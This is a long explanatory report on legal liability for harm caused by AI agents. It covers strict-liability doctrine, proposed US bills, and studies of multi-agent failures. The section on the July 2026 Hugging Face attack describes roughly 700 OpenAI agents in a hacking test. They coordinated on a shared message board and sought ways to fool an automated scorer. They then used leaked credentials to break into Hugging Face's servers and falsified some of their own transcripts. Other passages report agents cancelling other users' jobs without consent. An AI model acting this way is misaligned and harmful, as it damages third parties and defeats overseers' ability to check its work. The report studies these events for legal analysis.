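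Strict liability can also stop worthwhile deployments. If this deployment gave other people $90,000 of benefits that the company could not charge for, it would do $20,000 more good than harm, but the company would still drop it. Partly for this reason, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes to cap what developers pay for the worst AI accidents, as the law does for nuclear power operators. Developers would be strictly liable up to the cap, and nobody else would be liable to the victims.

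Victims could instead insure themselves, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers more efficient than liability without fault. Insurance would compensate victims who had bought it, but it would give the company no reason to drop the $60,000 deployment.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting, and could add the development of frontier AI without a statute. Gabriel Weil, who favours this, describes "abnormally dangerous" activities in *Your AI Breaks It?* as uncommon ones that can create large risks for others even if the people doing them are careful. Under the similar test in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm despite reasonable care, and must not be in common usage.

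Ordinary agent accidents often fail the first part of this test. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway car near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable, because careful handling could have prevented the leak. A developer could make the same argument about the $400,000 payment, because a block on new payees would have stopped it. Weil's argument is stronger for dangers that nobody yet knows how to remove, such as a model that learns to pursue goals its developer never intended.

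Whether frontier AI is in common usage depends on which activity a court considers. Many people use AI agents, but only a few companies train the models. A comparison with electricity transmission favours the developers. The Restatement's commentary counts transmission as common usage because it serves most buildings, even though few companies do it.

The tests courts apply also give some support to Ryan Calo's prediction that they will not impose strict liability on AI they consider useful. Under the previous Restatement, which many states still follow, judges weigh an activity's value to the community against its dangers. A legislature can override this test by declaring frontier AI abnormally dangerous.

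Another doubt is whether AI belongs in this category at all. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) points out that strict liability presumes a source of danger that someone can recognise and control. Dynamite fits that description because its harms stay within predictable limits, but *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) argues that AI does not. The Restatement weakens this objection because it requires only that the risk be foreseeable, and people have warned about the risks of advanced AI for years. The objection would matter more in a dispute over whether a particular harm came from the danger that justified strict liability.

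Courts can apply that limit strictly. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting more than two miles away frightened mother minks on a farm into killing their kittens. Washington's Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because the risk of frightening minks is not what makes blasting dangerous. Misreading an invoice likewise has little to do with the dangers people fear from frontier AI, and it causes no physical harm.

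Strict liability is even narrower in English law. The rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) imposes it when something dangerous escapes from land, but the courts have confined the rule to property damage from unusual uses of land.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability cannot deter a catastrophe that is too large for anyone to pay for, or that leaves no one to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such events. He proposes charging companies for that risk in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Courts normally reserve these damages, which go beyond compensation, for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either.

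For example, suppose a release carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, which amounts to $100 million of expected harm, and a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident that the company can pay for. To make the company take the full risk into account, a court would have to award $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, because a 1 in 10 chance of paying $1 billion also has an expected cost of $100 million. These probabilities would be extremely hard to estimate, and two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

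Weil would treat an accident as a near miss, and award punitive damages, only where the most cost-effective way to reduce the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. A better invoice reader would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so the client's case would not qualify. The PocketOS case is harder to classify. A token that could only manage web domains would have prevented the deletion without making the model safer, but training the agent not to search for other people's credentials might have prevented the deletion and made the model safer.

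The Hugging Face incident is a better candidate. According to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks. Preventing such behaviour would plausibly reduce the risk of something far worse.

Weil accepts that companies might respond by eliminating the warning signs without doing much about the catastrophic risk, so he would base the award heavily on how closely the two risks move together. The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be lawful. If the smaller accident cost $5 million, a $1 billion award would be 200 times the compensation.

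Weil's framework also includes liability insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). The framework remains an academic proposal that courts or legislatures would have to adopt. In October, Weil (2026) was still calling for legal changes in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

### The Institute's bill for catastrophes

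The Future of Life Institute has written a second model bill for the states, alongside its product liability bill. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. It applies only if a model causes one of the following:

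- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset vital to the state's security, economy, health or safety
- more than $1 billion of property damage over twelve months

Only frontier developers would be liable under the bill, which defines them as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that develop or control a model capable of catastrophic harm. If several such companies contributed to a model, the victim could recover full damages from any one of them. Application builders, deployers, users, cloud providers and universities would be exempt, but victims could still sue them under other laws.

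Under the bill, developers would keep few defences. They could not argue that they had taken care, that they had followed industry practice or that the model had acted on its own. They could still dispute causation or deny that the harm reached the threshold. The bill has no provision for reducing compensation because a victim was careless. It would override contracts that limit liability or force victims into arbitration.

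The threshold could produce odd results. Deaths within twelve months count towards the 100 even if they come from separate accidents involving different models, as long as the models have the same developer. A developer whose models killed 99 people in that period would face only ordinary law, but one more death could bring the other 99 families' claims under strict liability too. A family bereaved in January might therefore not know until December whether strict liability applies. The six-year limit for suing, which runs from when someone discovers the injury or should have, gives them time to find out.

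The Institute published the bill in July 2026. As a template, it has no force until a state enacts it.

### The CLAIM Act and the Hawley–Murphy bill

Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would make developers responsible for harm caused by their agents even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. The bill is meant to help third parties, so it would suit the client well. Removing the defence of reasonable care would matter most in version B of the payment, where the developer could otherwise argue that even good protection sometimes fails to stop a prompt injection.

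Trahan released the CLAIM Act as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to a press release distributed by Targeted News Service. To become law, it would have to be formally introduced and then pass both chambers.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, is based on fault, although it is sometimes grouped with strict liability proposals. According to 葉, it would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew or should have known that the agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss. A developer could therefore defend itself by showing that its safeguards were reasonable.

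Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley's plan slightly differently, as liability for "reckless" design and deployment. The difference matters because recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, while a developer that "should have known" may only have been careless.

Under either version, prosecutors and victims would no longer have to show that someone meant the agent to break in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that state tort law was flexible enough to support some claims. But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, which would go further than Hawley's bill.

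### Open models, small firms and careless deployers

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run or modify a copy. The developer can't monitor how those copies are used, correct a flaw in all of them or withdraw the model. The Institute's bill would make the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any deployment or modified version within five years of release. If someone removed the safeguards and used the model to attack a power grid, the original developer could owe the whole loss.

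An economist might say strict liability is working properly here, because the decision to publish the weights creates the risk. But open models also have unusually large benefits that their developers can't charge for. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have told policymakers that open models improve defence and transparency, according to 葉. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts this. If the companies are right, strict liability could stop some releases that would do more good than harm.

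The bill limits the rule to foreseeable harm, but this would bring back much of the argument that strict liability is supposed to avoid. Misuse in general is easy to foresee. The security company Mindgard has already got Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. A victim would have to enforce an American judgment against a company in China, so the rule might fall more heavily on American developers than on foreign ones.

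The effect on small firms depends on where the proposal sets the threshold. The Institute's bill exempts almost all of them from strict liability, but developers would probably pass some of the cost on to them in higher prices. A rule without a threshold could make a small application builder directly liable. A large developer can spread a $10 million loss across its customers, while a five-person company would need insurance or would fail. Strict liability might save small companies some legal costs, since no one would have to argue about whether they had been careful. Still, if a product can't earn enough to cover the harm it causes, exempting its maker leaves victims to subsidise it.

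A more serious difficulty is that deployers may take too little care if only developers pay for accidents. Suppose the deployer of the earlier agent, which had a 1% chance of causing a $10 million loss, could halve that chance by spending $1,000 on a payee block. This would reduce expected harm by $50,000, but the deployer would have no financial reason to do it. Strict liability for developers therefore works better if careless deployers remain liable too.

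The Institute's bill preserves such claims. However, a developer that has paid the victims could recover under the bill only from other developers, and would have to rely on general state law to recover from a careless deployer. The bill would also void any promise a deployer made in advance to cover the developer's liability.

### Safe harbours and the White House position

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025) would move the law in the opposite direction by making a developer immune from civil liability for errors when a "learned professional" uses its product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and the model's specification, and give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failures. It would have to update these within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new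 failure, and would lose the immunity if a missing update led to harm.

The immunity would cover ordinary negligence, but not recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. In the earlier example, a developer that carelessly skipped the $30,000 precaution would save that sum and add $100,000 to other people's expected losses. Lummis argues that informed professionals can judge whether a tool is suitable. An accountant who learns that a product often misreads invoices can choose another, but that helps only with failures the developer knows about, and the immunity would give the developer less reason to look for others.

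If the accounting firm's work qualified as professional services, the client could lose its negligence claim against the developer and would depend even more on the firm. Lummis introduced the bill on 12 June 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its proposed start date of 1 December 2025 has passed, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Other safe harbours would leave victims better off. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes strict liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, reverting to fault-based liability for weaker systems and in other specified cases. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* describes a related proposal, in which government certification would protect a company from most lawsuits while uncertified AI remained subject to strict liability. This would give companies a reason to submit to safety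 checks. But certification would be only as reliable as those checks, and an agent given new tools or permissions afterwards might behave quite differently from the one that passed.

The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also thinks existing liability law would work better than new regulation. President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, according to Eastland. On 9 October the administration's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm", but did not say what would happen if they failed to do so.

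Bessent's words sound like strict liability, but existing American law mostly requires proof of fault or a defect, and often excludes financial loss. The task force's warning does not give victims a legal claim, and neither do the safety commitments that AI executives signed at the White House in September, which Trump called "morally binding". The administration would prefer to avoid new laws, but it needs at least one if it wants creators to pay for the harm their systems cause.

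Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung support tort liability, but mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the central problem of developers imposing risks on other people. But he too considers existing law inadequate.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have been working on a compromise that would impose a duty of care, which is a fault standard, on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could prevent states from adopting the Institute's bill.

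### Ordinary financial losses

A catastrophe threshold does not change who bears the client's $400,000 loss. Reaching $1 billion would take 2,500 such payments, and even then a court might not count misdirected money as "damage to property". An agent failure that disrupted the banking system could qualify as harm to critical infrastructure, but the Institute's bill does not make clear whether each business could then recover its purely financial loss.

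Strict liability without a threshold of harm may not help the client either. Weil's approach, which relies on the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, concerns physical harm. The Hawley–Murphy bill does not require a catastrophe, but it applies to hacking, and paying the wrong company is not hacking. Even if the client did not have to prove fault, the economic loss rule would still stand in the way.

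| Proposal | Could the client recover its $400,000 from the developer or builder? |
|---|---|
| Weil's strict liability | Probably not, because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged |
| The Institute's catastrophe bill | No, because the loss is far below the threshold |
| CLAIM Act | Only if the harm it covers includes purely financial loss |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Almost certainly not, because the agent did not hack anything |
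| RISE Act | It creates no claim, and could remove a negligence claim against the developer |
| Senator Blackburn's draft | Possibly, because it covers financial harm |

Barnes & Thornburg report that Blackburn's draft would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers for financial harm as well as injury. A business client would still need the right to sue, and the AI LEAD Act, for example, may not give it that right.

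A reasonable argument for treating ordinary financial losses differently from catastrophes is that deployers can prevent many of them cheaply, and businesses can negotiate over them or insure against them. This argument is less convincing when a single flaw in a widely used model costs 100,000 people $2,000 each. Together they would lose $200 million, well below the Institute's threshold, and few of them would find it worth hiring an expert to prove that the developer had been careless.

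## How groups of agents cause harm, and why it is hard to trace

Even under strict liability, a claimant must show whose system caused the loss. This is easy when a single agent pays an invoice, because the records show which agent sent the money. But suppose the accounting firm uses one agent to read invoices, a second to match them with supplier records, a third to approve payments and a fourth to make them. If $400,000 goes to the wrong company, the fourth agent was following the third's approval, and the third was relying on a record. Tracing the loss is even harder if some of the agents belong to the supplier, the bank or a stranger.

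### Errors passed along

In the simplest kind of group failure, one agent makes a mistake and the others rely on it. Say the reading agent gets an account number wrong, and the matching agent copies the wrong number into the supplier's record. When the approving agent compares the invoice data with the record, they match because both contain the same error. If each of the four agents handles 99% of invoices correctly and none catches another's mistakes, only about 96% of payments will be right.

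An agent may also act before it has read what another agent sent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated 77 scenarios in which several people needed the same limited resource. It compared teams in which each person had their own agent with a single "coordinator" agent that served everyone. In some scenarios, 4 to 16 people shared a food order or a booking, and one of them made a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator fulfilled the request about twice as often as the teams did.

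In 94–99% of the completed team runs, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request, but the message was in the text its model was working from when it placed the order in only 47–67%. The order met the request in 56–68% of runs when the message was in that text, compared with 19–36% when it was missing.

The researchers then repeated failed runs with a new rule in the ordering platform that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the agent honoured the request in 73% of these runs, compared with 46% when the researchers repeated them without the rule. In a lawsuit over such an order, the person who made the request could prove that their agent passed it on, and the other agent's deployer could prove that its agent never processed it. The easiest fix was a change to the platform, which neither of them controls.

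### Competition for a shared resource

Agents can also make a group worse off even when each one serves its own user sensibly. The table shows how close teams and coordinators came to the best possible result in three of the environments Paliskara and colleagues tested. The agents in these teams could message each other.

| Shared resource | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
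|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for adding code to a release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Full clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the first environment, researchers asked agents to run jobs on a computing budget too small to cover every job. The agents had to decide which jobs mattered most, and often none did. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models instead cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. The group usually scored higher in those runs, but a user whose job was cancelled is in much the same position as the stranger who lost a place in the gym class.

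The clinic was fully booked, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone else's appointment. A run counted as a success only if the urgent patient was booked in time and the other patient got a new appointment. In some scenarios, facts about a patient's condition arrived over several calls. For 80% of the patients Opus 5 teams failed in those scenarios, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, but none made the booking.

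Giving every agent clearer instructions, such as telling it to book before ending the call, raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, which was higher than the coordinator's. This result would help a claimant suing a clinic that runs all the agents, because it shows that a cheap precaution works. But a different fix worked in each environment, so a deployer would probably have to test its own group of agents to find the right one. And if the agents belong to different patients, there may be nobody who can instruct them all.

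### Feedback between similar agents

Agents that run on the same model tend to respond to the same information in the same way. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road.

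A related experiment, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), gave agents two places to send nine waiting jobs, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. In all 24 runs in which agents on one model saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger place, so they completed six jobs when eight were possible.

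Neither experiment involved a faulty agent in the usual sense, and the warning about the routing tip was true. A transport company that lost money this way might blame the developer, whose model made the agents so alike, but the developer would reply that each choice was reasonable given what the agent had read.

Financial markets have had similar problems for years. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. US regulators traced the crash mainly to one large automated sell order and how other trading programs reacted to it and to each other. Five years later, prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash by placing orders he intended to cancel. If it takes that long to name a contributor in a heavily recorded market, the customers of a few dozen small businesses have little hope of doing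 it themselves.

### Responsibility that no agent takes

People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found something similar in AI agents. They asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

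The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and savings. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all using the same model, usually over about 30 runs each.

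The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A deployer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or of the same team on a different task.

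In the sepsis task, each coder wrote one part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, although an AI model labelled the behaviours and the statistics cannot prove cause and effect. The explanation was weaker for the news task.

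The best results came from making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with power to change any part of it, and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat.

A claimant would struggle to blame any one coding agent, because all eight finished their assigned work. Deployers usually want agents to stay within their tasks, and an agent that rewrites others' work uninvited could itself cause harm. The stronger claim is against whoever designed the team. Adding a safety lead is the sort of reasonable alternative design that American product liability law often requires a claimant to show, and now that the study is public, builders will find it harder to say that nobody knew of the problem.

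### The Hugging Face attack

Agents can also cooperate deliberately, even when their deployer has tried to keep them apart. The best-documented example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from OpenAI's records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

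OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving it had succeeded. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose filters against dangerous hacking OpenAI had switched off for the test.

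The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they all downloaded software from the same internal repository and could see traces of each other's activity there. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used the repository to leave a message asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it as a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

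The agents soon worked out how to produce correct flags without breaking into anything. Their written reasoning shows that many held off submitting them because they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Most of the board's work before the attack went into finding ways around this check, which OpenAI had never built, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell.

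One agent became the main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work traceable to this organiser. Other agents acted as recruiters, pressing agents with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin their own test results but might help the rest.

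The attack grew out of this project. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. The agents hoped that data held by Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. Early the next morning, the same agent found that a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's server release unrelated data. Another agent confirmed it, and hundreds abandoned their other projects to join. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on the company's servers, and it quickly became one of the attack's coordinators.

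More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined the attack, and about 700 took part overall. Many recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical, but joined because it might help the group. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which may partly explain why they accepted assignments from each other. The attack faded on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, including those of every main coordinator the investigators had identified.

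It is hard to say which agent was responsible. The one that started the board had only asked for help. The organiser mostly assigned work on deceiving the scorer. The agent that found the credentials and the first way in is easier to blame, but hundreds of others were looking for the same things, and one of them might have succeeded a few hours later. Removing almost any one of the 700 agents would have made little difference.

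### What the investigators needed

Few claimants could expect as much access as this investigation had. OpenAI let the three investigators work at its offices for six days over three visits, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. It gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which are records of everything an agent read, reasoned and did. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. This was too much for the investigators to read themselves, so AI agents did most of the reading and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

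The investigators' findings depended heavily on which records they received. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out that this set was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. The investigators then revised their report substantially. A claimant who received only the first set might have understood the break-in but missed much of how the agents organised it.

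Even in the larger set, most transcripts were missing small parts, and none showed when each action took place, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate the times. They also could not run the main model to test how it behaved, or search OpenAI's systems directly. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. When agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to deceive the scorer, not to hide from people.

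The AI agents that helped with the analysis were another weakness. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators found no sign that these agents had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach went. A claimant would still have to investigate both, because a negligence claim would depend heavily on the safeguards and the amount of compensation on the extent of the breach.

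### Demands, investigations and lawsuits

Hugging Face did not immediately sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and provide $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's users could build cyber defences (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. It later opened its records to the investigators, but let them publish at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

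In early August, 15 state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection, data-privacy and other laws. They asked it to preserve its records and stop certain high-risk security tests, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. The Iowa Attorney General, who led the group, also wanted assurances that OpenAI would not punish whistleblowers. Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

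On 29 September a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), CNBC described this as apparently the first public case to try to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue AI systems. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. LASST is asking for an injunction, not damages. This court order would forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission.

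LASST says that OpenAI violated California's anti-hacking statute. It is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private claimants seek an injunction against unlawful business practices if they have themselves lost money or property. To meet that requirement, LASST says it diverted staff and funds to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so LASST has a reasonable basis for suing, but OpenAI can dispute the facts.

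Knowledge will be harder to prove. The anti-hacking statute applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access or causes it. LASST argues that the agents acted knowingly, and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Courts have not recognised software as having intent, which is a problem for the argument about the agents. The argument about employees is more conventional and relies on OpenAI's decisions to switch off the safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not complete as intended. LASST also cites AB 316, California's ban on blaming the AI, but that law does not prove that anyone at the company knew.

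OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". The case is at an early stage, and others have followed. On 12 November four non-profits, whose lawyers include LASST's founder, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI took days to discover the July attack. It also lists incidents involving other targets, including an Australian government healthcare database and the Philadelphia police, who allegedly received a false report from an AI agent.

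Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's own lawsuit against OpenAI, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The state wants the court to order changes at the company (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with the rights of the general public (Associated Press, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

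None of these claimants has to establish whether the organiser, the agent that found the credentials or the last agent to join was most to blame, because OpenAI ran all the agents. Hugging Face would know which company to sue for damages, but it would still have to prove a legal wrong and its losses.

If 700 businesses had each deployed one of the agents, Hugging Face would have to find out which businesses they were and what each agent had done. Each business could truthfully say that the attack would have happened without its agent, which would make the but-for test hard to meet. The accounting firm's client is in an easier position as long as the firm runs all four bill-paying agents. But if the firm bought them from four different builders, it needs to know which agent failed before it can recover any of the money.

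### Measuring how well anyone can find the fault

Researchers have tried to automate the search for the agent and step that caused a failure. In 2025 Zhang, Yin and colleagues published Who&When, a benchmark made from the records of 127 multi-agent systems that had failed at a task. In each record, human experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive error, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. This definition is close to the but-for test in law. The benchmark tests whether an AI model can find the same agent and step.

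The best method for finding the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step where the error occurred was right 14.2% of the time. Showing the model the whole record at once worked better for identifying the agent than going through it step by step, but worse for locating the error.

Later methods improved on this. In September 2025, a technique called Abduct, Act, Predict had the model propose a correction to a suspicious step and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. It found the step that caused the failure in about 47% of failures by automatically generated teams, up from 17%, and in about 29% of failures by a more complex team that people had designed, up from 12%. Another project, AgenTracer, created training examples by changing steps in recorded runs and replaying them. A small model trained on these examples outperformed much larger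 ones. AI models have become far more capable since 2025, so current systems may do much better.

However, better models will not solve the whole problem. The benchmark assumes that each failure has one decisive error. That fits the misread account number in the accounting firm's team, but not 50 agents crowding onto a road, or an attack in which hundreds of participants could replace each other. The experts' answers are also judgements that a lawyer could dispute. For example, the reading agent made the earliest error in the invoice case, but the firm might reasonably blame the approving agent, whose purpose was to catch such errors.

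The Hugging Face investigation suggests that tracing messages is easier than deciding who was to blame. Wijk and colleagues looked for the action that had produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But OpenAI had already collected the records of every agent.

### Identifiers and shared logs

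When agents belong to different owners, a claimant may not know whom to ask for records. It would help if each agent had an identifier, a label on its messages and actions that leads to the company answerable for it. The label might also show the agent's model, builder and permissions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed such identifiers, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. Payment systems such as Visa's already identify agents to merchants, but an agent that sends an email or edits a shared file usually carries no such label.

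Names that agents choose for themselves do not identify them reliably. On the Hugging Face message board, the names of the agent that started the board and the later organiser differed only in what followed "PHASEONE". Wijk and colleagues at first thought the word meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A reliable identifier would need a cryptographic signature, so that one agent could not pass itself off as another, and somebody would have to check that the company behind the agent exists and can be sued.

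Identifiers show only who took part, so to find out what happened, a court also needs logs that can be matched across companies. Suppose a supplier's agent sends new bank details to the accounting firm's agent, and the payment goes to the wrong account. The supplier's log may show the right account number and the firm's log the wrong one. If both companies record the same message number, the exact content and the time by a common clock, an expert can see whether the account number changed before or after it reached the firm. OpenAI's investigators had to reconstruct the times of actions within a single company, and doing so across several would be much harder.

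Each company should store its log where its agents cannot alter it, since agents at OpenAI managed to falsify some of theirs. Companies will be reluctant to show competitors their customers' data or how their agents work, so each could keep its own log and give the others only a digital fingerprint of each entry. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the content, but if a court ordered the company to produce the log, checking it against the fingerprints would show whether any entry had been changed.

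A company might still prefer to keep few records if they could be used against it. Courts can discourage this by counting missing records against a defendant, and platforms could refuse to deal with agents that have no identifier. A fraudster's agent will not identify itself honestly, but platforms could turn it away more easily if they accepted only signed identifiers.

Even complete records would not always reveal a wrongdoer. In the road experiment, they would show 50 agents reading the same accurate warning and making the same choice. If each agent had a different owner, every owner could produce a full record of its agent's conduct with no mistake in it.

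## Legal rules for harm with many causes

A court may find nobody liable even when every log survives and every agent's owner is known, because courts ordinarily test causation one defendant at a time. A hypothetical market crash illustrates the problem.

Forty firms each have a trading agent that holds the same thinly traded bond. After some news, each agent sells $1 million of the bond within a second. Once sales reach $25 million, other investors' automatic sell orders begin and the price collapses, so sales by any 25 of the agents would have been enough. A pension fund that has to sell its holding that day loses $80 million. A real court might well reject the fund's claim at the start, because investors don't ordinarily owe each other a duty not to sell and the loss is purely financial. We assume here that it doesn't, so that the dispute is only about causation and fault.

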